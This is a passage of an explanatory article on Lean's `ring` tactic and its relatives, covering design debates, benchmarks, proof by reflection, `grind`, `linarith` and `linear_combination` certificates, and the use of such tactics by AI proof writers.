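The basic `ring` tactic does not rewrite inside atoms. It treats sin (x + y) and sin (y + x) as two unrelated variables, so it cannot prove that their sum is 2 · sin (x + y). `ring_nf` can, because it also normalises the expressions inside the sines. It also works on statements that aren't equations. For example, it can change P(x + x + x) into P(x · 3) and leave the user to continue from there.

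When `ring` fails, it tries `ring_nf` and prints a message suggesting that the user call `ring_nf` directly. Massot (2023), in *ring vs ring_nf*, asked why Lean should show users this message when the second attempt succeeds, as it does for f(ab) = f(ba). Carneiro answered that the example is not an equation about rings, and that `ring` is "not a kitchen sink tactic". He wanted it to fail so that users would learn what it was for. Scott Morrison added that the failed first attempt wastes time.

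### Speed

After Carneiro fixed the 2018 bug, `ring` could prove the full expansion of (a + b)¹¹, but (a + b)¹² timed out when Buzzard tried it. Two years later, Baanen compared `ring_exp` with the Lean 3 `ring` on randomly generated expressions. `ring_exp` was about 3.9 times slower overall and 1.7 times slower on linear expressions, which have no products of variables. It was 20 times faster on x⁵⁰ · x⁵⁰ = x¹⁰⁰, however.

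Random expressions may not be typical of what mathematicians write. Buzzard had consistently found `ring_exp` faster than `ring`, by 30 percent in a proof he was working on, and asked why Baanen reported the random tests at all. Baanen (2020) replied in *Updated `ring_exp` paper* that `ring_exp` was about 30 percent faster at proving (1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)(x − 1) = x⁵ − 1, but four times slower at (x − 1)⁴ = (1 − x)⁴. Carneiro was already speeding up `ring`. He planned to copy the performance tricks from `ring_exp` and, if possible, merge the two tactics without making either slower.

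The Lean 4 rewrite merged `ring` and `ring_exp`, so Baanen's figures describe tactics that are no longer in use. The current `ring` is fast enough for most work. Mellendijk found that `ring` took a total of 36 seconds when compiling all of Mathlib. He also tested it on expressions as large as (x + y)⁴⁰.

### Coefficients with variables

Mellendijk's own tactic, `algebra`, extends the method to expressions that mix two number systems. Polynomials are the main example. In Mathlib, the function C turns a number into a constant polynomial, so a user might write

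(X + C(a))² = X² + C(2a) · X + C(a²).

`ring` cannot prove this because it treats C(a), C(2a) and C(a²) as three unrelated atoms. Mellendijk gave this example when announcing the new tactics in October 2025, in the thread *Tactic for polynomial/algebra* (Lau 2025).

The usual workaround is to simplify first, replacing C(2a) with 2 · C(a) and C(a²) with C(a)². This fails for C(1/3) + C(2/3) = 1. Polynomials do not form a field, because not every nonzero polynomial has an inverse, so Mathlib's tools cannot move C past the division. It works better to add 1/3 and 2/3 as rational numbers before applying C.

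`algebra` does this by allowing any expression in the smaller number system as a coefficient, and it uses `ring` to keep each coefficient in normal form. The polynomial (X + C(a))² therefore has three terms, with coefficients 1, 2a and a². In `ring` itself, each product ends in a rational number, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic. Mellendijk rewrote the code so that other tactics could supply their own coefficients and arithmetic.

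A companion tactic, `match_coefficients`, can turn an equation between polynomials into equations between their coefficients. Given (X + C(a))² = X² + C(c) · X + C(b), it leaves the user to prove a² = b and 2a = c. The main `algebra` tactic is in Mathlib. When the paper appeared, Mellendijk was still working to add the companion tactics.

To test `algebra`, Mellendijk replaced every explicit call to `ring` in Mathlib with it. All but three replacements worked. In those three, `algebra` had picked a coefficient system without subtraction or inverses, and it succeeded once Mellendijk chose a suitable one by hand. The replaced calls took 12 seconds with `ring` and 16 with `algebra`, but the comparison is rough because the measurements were rounded to whole seconds. Calls to `ring` made by other tactics, which the test did not change, took another 24 seconds.

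On larger expressions, such as 1 + (x + y)ⁿ = (y + x)ⁿ + 1 for n up to 40, `algebra` did about 50 percent more work than `ring`. Mellendijk therefore hesitated to make `algebra` the default, though users would hardly notice the difference in everyday proofs. The more flexible coefficients could also help `ring`. Mellendijk suggests adding exact arithmetic for algebraic numbers such as √2, so that `ring` could simplify expressions containing them.

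## What building proofs costs in checking and saves in writing

`ring` writes out its calculation as a long chain of lemmas, and the kernel checks every one. The Coq tactic whose design Carneiro borrowed omits most of the chain by using *proof by reflection*. Its normalising program was proved correct once, and Coq's kernel runs that program each time someone uses the tactic. Carneiro tried reflection in Lean too, but kept explicit proofs for `ring`, mainly because Lean's kernel was slow at running programs.

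### A toy version of ring

On June 12, 2018, about two hours after fixing the bug in `ring`, Carneiro posted a small reflective version in Buzzard's thread. It handles polynomials in one variable. To prove (x + 1) · (x + 1) = x · x + 2 · x + 1, it works in three steps:

1. A short tactic translates each side into data. The left side becomes `mul (add X (const 1)) (add X (const 1))`.
2. A function called `to_poly` turns the data into a list of coefficients, constant term first. `X` becomes [0, 1] and `const 1` becomes [1], so x + 1 is [1, 1] and its square is [1, 2, 1]. The right side also gives [1, 2, 1].
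3. A theorem says that two expressions with the same list are equal for every x.

Only the translation of a formula into data has to be a tactic, because an ordinary Lean function applied to (x + 1) · (x + 1) receives a number and has no access to the formula. Once the formula is data, ordinary functions can process it, and users can prove theorems about those functions.

The finished proof term contains the translated expressions, a short proof that they stand for the original ones, the theorem from step 3, and `rfl`. Normally `rfl` proves that something equals itself, but here it has to prove that the two lists are equal, and the kernel can only confirm this by running `to_poly` on both sides. Carneiro called this a "heavy" `rfl`. His real `ring` had no such step, because every lemma matched its place in the proof exactly. Its proofs therefore grow with the difficulty of the calculation,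 while a reflective proof stays about as long as the statement.

Carneiro left the list arithmetic and its correctness proofs to Buzzard as an exercise, and Buzzard posted his solution that night. The next morning he found that the tactic could not prove (x + 1) + (−1 · x + 1) = 2, because it represented the left side as [2, 0] and the right side as [2]. Carneiro suggested comparing the lists with a test that ignores trailing zeros. Like the bug in `ring`, this one made the tactic incomplete but not unsound. Carneiro could fix `ring` by changing only its code, but Buzzard also had to prove that the new equality test was correct.

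He also asked why the toy used a special type for whole numbers. The Lean 3 kernel calculated with ordinary integers in unary, counting up one at a time, so Carneiro had used a binary type. The experimental tactic *ring2* took the same approach further. It used Horner form and allowed several atoms, which it kept in a separate table so that the program the kernel ran handled only their index numbers.

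### The argument for reflection

In *Styles of reflective tactics*, Mou (2024), who had written a small reflective tactic himself, asked why `ring` and `abel` weren't reflective. Their code mixes the algebra with the construction of proof terms, which he found harder to write and debug than ordinary Lean functions. He also expected reflection to produce shorter proof terms, because one use of a correctness theorem would replace all the rewriting steps.

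Carneiro agreed that the terms would be shorter but thought length was the wrong measure. He imagined a proof of P ≠ NP that has the kernel search every proof up to some astronomical length and take the first one that works. If such a proof exists, this description is correct and very short, but nobody could ever check it. The relevant measure for `ring` is how much work the kernel has to do, and Lean's kernel was much better at applying lemmas than at evaluating recursive functions. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, gave the same explanation. Coq's kernel evaluates recursive functions much faster, which is why reflective tactics are more common in Coq.

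Carneiro also pointed out that a tactic can search hard for a short proof and give the kernel only the proof it finds. To prove that two long sums are equal, for example, it could match large chunks instead of sorting every term. A reflective tactic can do something similar if its program accepts the result of the search as a certificate. Mou objected that `abel` does no such search and just normalises both sides. Carneiro conceded that there was probably little to gain in that case.

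His remaining arguments for building proofs were practical, and he called the choice "very much a pragmatic engineering decision". Someone has to prove a reflective tactic correct before anyone can use it, and he thought this was generally harder than writing a tactic that builds proofs. Explicit proofs are also easier to move to another kernel, because they don't depend on how well that kernel runs programs.

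*LEAN-SMT*, a later project by Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), shows how much proving a reflective procedure can require. The tool sends Lean statements to an outside solver and reconstructs the solver's proofs in Lean. One component, `poly_norm`, is a reflective normaliser for polynomials, and proving it correct took around 70 theorems and 620 lines of Lean. Not all of this is extra work, since `ring` needs its own library of lemmas. But the team used reflection for only 5 of the roughly 200 kinds of proof step that the tool supports. They rebuilt most proofs step by step, partly because the kernel is slow and partly because any change to a verified checker means redoing its correctness proof.

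There is less evidence on speed. Carneiro once wrote `ring` both ways, and the reflective version was 20 to 50 percent slower in his tests. Wojciech Nawrocki compared `ring2` with `ring` in Lean 3 and found `ring2` faster in some cases, but he described his benchmarks as "a bit sketchy" and wanted someone to repeat them in Lean 4. When Joachim Breitner asked five months later whether working Lean 4 versions of both tactics existed, nobody in the thread offered any. Even if Carneiro's figures still hold, the gap is no larger than the one between `ring` and `algebra`, which matters little in everyday proofs.

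### grind and the newer timings

Lean now has a reflective ring solver in regular use as part of `grind`, a general tactic. According to de Moura's *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean* (2026), he and Kim Morrison developed `grind`, which arrived in Lean 4.22. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to a whiteboard where several solvers, including one for commutative rings, write facts for the others to use. Mellendijk notes that the ring solver uses reflection but does not support variable exponents, so it cannot fully replace `ring`.

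The solver can be very fast. In Amin's (2025) thread in *Proof by reflection*, Junyan Xu used Lean's general tactic `decide` to prove (1 + X)¹¹ = 1 + X¹¹ for polynomials with coefficients modulo 11, which took 3 seconds. The identity holds because all the middle coefficients in the expansion are multiples of 11. Kyle Miller's proof with `grind` took 28 milliseconds on his machine. But both methods are reflective, since `decide` also makes the kernel run a program, so the difference came from how they were written, and we can learn little about `ring` from it.

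In *grind and ordered ring* (Meiburg, 2025), Heather Macbeth reported that `grind` proved x³ · x⁴² = x⁴⁵ in 66 milliseconds with only a small part of Mathlib loaded, but took 1,091 milliseconds with all of it. `ring` did not seem to slow down in this way. Böving traced the delay to `grind`'s preparations, during which it searched Mathlib for a property of the number system that this proof didn't require. The delay was unrelated to the kernel's speed, and a better search could remove it.

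In *Which is faster, grind or ring* (Cookie Guy, 2026), a user asked which of the two tactics was faster, but nobody replied with a measurement. Violeta Hernández recommended `ring` for ring identities regardless of speed, because readers can then tell what kind of step they are looking at.

There is better evidence on portability. Lean Kernel Arena is a website that tests and times proof checkers for Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Kernel Arena Update*, listed five checkers in February, and the site has since added many more. One of its tests, *Test "perf/grind-ring-5"*, is a large `grind` proof that requires the checker to evaluate programs quickly. These are some of the results:

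| Checker | Time |
|---|---|
| nano-lean | 0.21 s |
| nanoda | 1.37 s |
| official kernel | 2.18 s |
| lean4lean (Carneiro's) | 2.83 s |
| nanobruijn | 6.34 s |

Of 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, 29 accepted the proof. Three declined the test, two wrongly rejected the proof and two ran out of time. The failures fit Carneiro's warning about portability, although some of these checkers may have trouble with ordinary proofs too. But the fastest checker took a tenth of the official kernel's time, so Lean's slowness at reflection seems to come largely from its present kernel. A faster kernel would weaken Carneiro's main reason for avoiding reflection.

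### Running compiled code

A reflective tactic can also avoid running its computation in the slow kernel. Lean compiles the verified program to machine code, runs it, and uses an axiom to pass the result to the kernel. Mohamed and colleagues found that this made `poly_norm` up to 25 times faster on very large expressions.

The drawback is that users must also trust the compiler. In Mou's thread, Böving said that the compiler was known to have bugs and that anyone extremely concerned about correctness should avoid this method. He still considered an error highly unlikely in LeanSAT, a tool for logic problems that used the method. LeanSAT's checking program has a correctness proof, and a separate solver has already reached the same answer.

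`ring` gets some of the same speed without the extra trust, because it uses compiled code only to search for the proof.

### What the user supplies

The saving for users is easiest to see in a proof that contains one small idea. De Moura's slides prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. If m = 2k + 1 and n = 2l + 1, the user has to find a number whose double is m + n, and supplies k + l + 1. `ring` then proves

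(2k + 1) + (2l + 1) = 2(k + l + 1).

If the user mistakenly supplies k + l, `ring` fails. The user has the idea, and the tactic does the algebra that confirms it.

Other tactics automate the idea as well and call `ring` for the algebra. One is `linarith`, which proves linear inequalities:

```
example (x y : ℝ) (h1 : x ≤ 3) (h2 : y ≤ 2*x) : x + y ≤ 9 := by linarith
```

`linarith` assumes the opposite, x + y > 9, and looks for a contradiction. With everything moved to one side, it has three facts:

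- 9 − x − y < 0
- x − 3 ≤ 0
- y − 2x ≤ 0

It then searches for nonnegative multipliers that make the variables cancel. Here 1, 3 and 1 work:

(9 − x − y) + 3(x − 3) + (y − 2x) = 0.

The three facts imply that the left side is less than 0, so 0 < 0, which is impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities over the real numbers contradict each other. The multipliers are a certificate, so no matter how `linarith` finds them, `ring` only has to prove the last identity, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic on its constants.

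### Carneiro's proposal of May 2020

The same idea works for polynomial equations. Stark (2020), in *groebner basis algorithm*, asked whether an outside algebra program could find certificates that `ring` would check, and called the imagined tactic `ring++`. Rob Lewis worried that if mathlib had a tactic that needed the algebra system SageMath, someone would have to keep the two working together and help users who hadn't installed SageMath.

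Carneiro suggested starting with a tactic that takes the certificate as input. The user would list some known equations, each with a coefficient, and the tactic would use `ring` to check that they add up to the desired equation. SageMath could supply the coefficients, but in many cases users could find them themselves. Buzzard liked the plan because it looked much easier to carry out.

Mathlib's `linear_combination` now does this. Buzzard's example from the thread was to prove a⁸ = b¹⁰ from a² = b² and a³ = b⁴:

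```
example (a b : ℤ) (h1 : a^2 = b^2) (h2 : a^3 = b^4) : a^8 = b^10 := by
  linear_combination a^6 * h1 + (b^6 + a^3*b^2) * h2
```

The coefficients look mysterious, but they come from replacing one factor at a time:

| Step | Equation used | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| a⁸ = a⁶b² | a² = b² | a⁶ |
| a⁶b² = a³b⁶ | a³ = b⁴ | a³b² |
| a³b⁶ = b¹⁰ | a³ = b⁴ | b⁶ |

Adding the three steps gives the certificate. `ring` then checks the identity

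a⁸ − b¹⁰ = a⁶(a² − b²) + (b⁶ + a³b²)(a³ − b⁴).

Both differences in brackets on the right are zero by assumption, so a⁸ = b¹⁰. If a coefficient were wrong, the identity would be false and `ring` would fail.

Buzzard also gave an example of the kind of problem that he said came up "annoyingly often". Given a + b = c + d and a² + b² = c² + d², he wanted to prove

a² − c² + eb − ed = d² − b² − ea + ec.

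At the time, he multiplied the first equation by e, expanded both sides with rewriting lemmas, and called `linarith`. With `linear_combination`, he would only need to write `e * h1 + h2`.

### Finding the coefficients automatically

When the coefficients are hard to guess, a program can find them using a *Gröbner basis*. This is a set of polynomials equivalent to the given ones, chosen so that repeated division shows whether another polynomial is a combination of them. According to *Formalizing Gröbner Basis Theory in Lean* (2026), the tactic `polyrith` gets its certificates from SageMath, and Lean then verifies them. Users can replace the call to `polyrith` with the certificate, so others can check the proof without SageMath. Carneiro had seen in 2020 that if a later change breaks the proof and nobody can work out new coefficients by hand, the maintainer needs SageMath again.

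*Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (2026) applies the same division of labour to questions about Gröbner bases themselves. For example, to prove that one polynomial is the remainder when another is divided by a set of polynomials, its tactic gets the quotients from an outside solver.

`grind` needs neither an outside program nor coefficients from the user. The Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)* explains that `grind` turns equations into rewriting rules and looks for places where two rules overlap. In one example, the goal is to prove yx = 1 from x²y = 1 and xy² = y. The two rules replace x²y with 1 and xy² with y. Both apply to x²y², where the first gives y and the second gives xy, so xy = y. Multiplying this by x gives x²y = xy. Since x²y = 1, xy = 1. To prove this with `linear_combination`, a user would have to find the coefficients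 1 − xy and x².

`grind` repeats its search every time Lean compiles the file, whereas `linear_combination` starts from coefficients that somebody has already found. Keeping those coefficients in the proof can therefore be worthwhile for a hard problem.

### How much people use them

In 2020, mathlib contained about 300 calls to `ring`, roughly half of them from `linarith`. Other tactics still account for much of its use, including about two thirds of its running time in Mellendijk's test, so many authors rely on `ring` without ever calling it directly.

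De Moura reported about 3,400 uses of `grind` in Mathlib by February 2026, and around 500 in each of three other projects, including Tao's Lean companion to his analysis textbook. He put the average reduction in code at 28 percent, but didn't say which proofs he had compared. Many of these uses don't involve algebra. In one example, a program that simplifies nested if-then-else expressions, Nawrocki's solution took about 300 lines, while the proof with `grind` takes one line once the program and its specification are in place.

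De Moura expects such tactics to remain useful as AI systems write more proofs, and compares them to calculators. An AI system can choose the strategy and leave routine steps to a tactic, which is more efficient and more reliable. If the tactic replaces fifty steps with one, the system also has far fewer possible proofs to search. He gives no measurements, and his examples are `grind` and two other tactics, but the argument also applies to `ring`. The hand-written proof of (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² needed ten rewrites in a workable order, while an AI system that calls `ring` has to find only one step.
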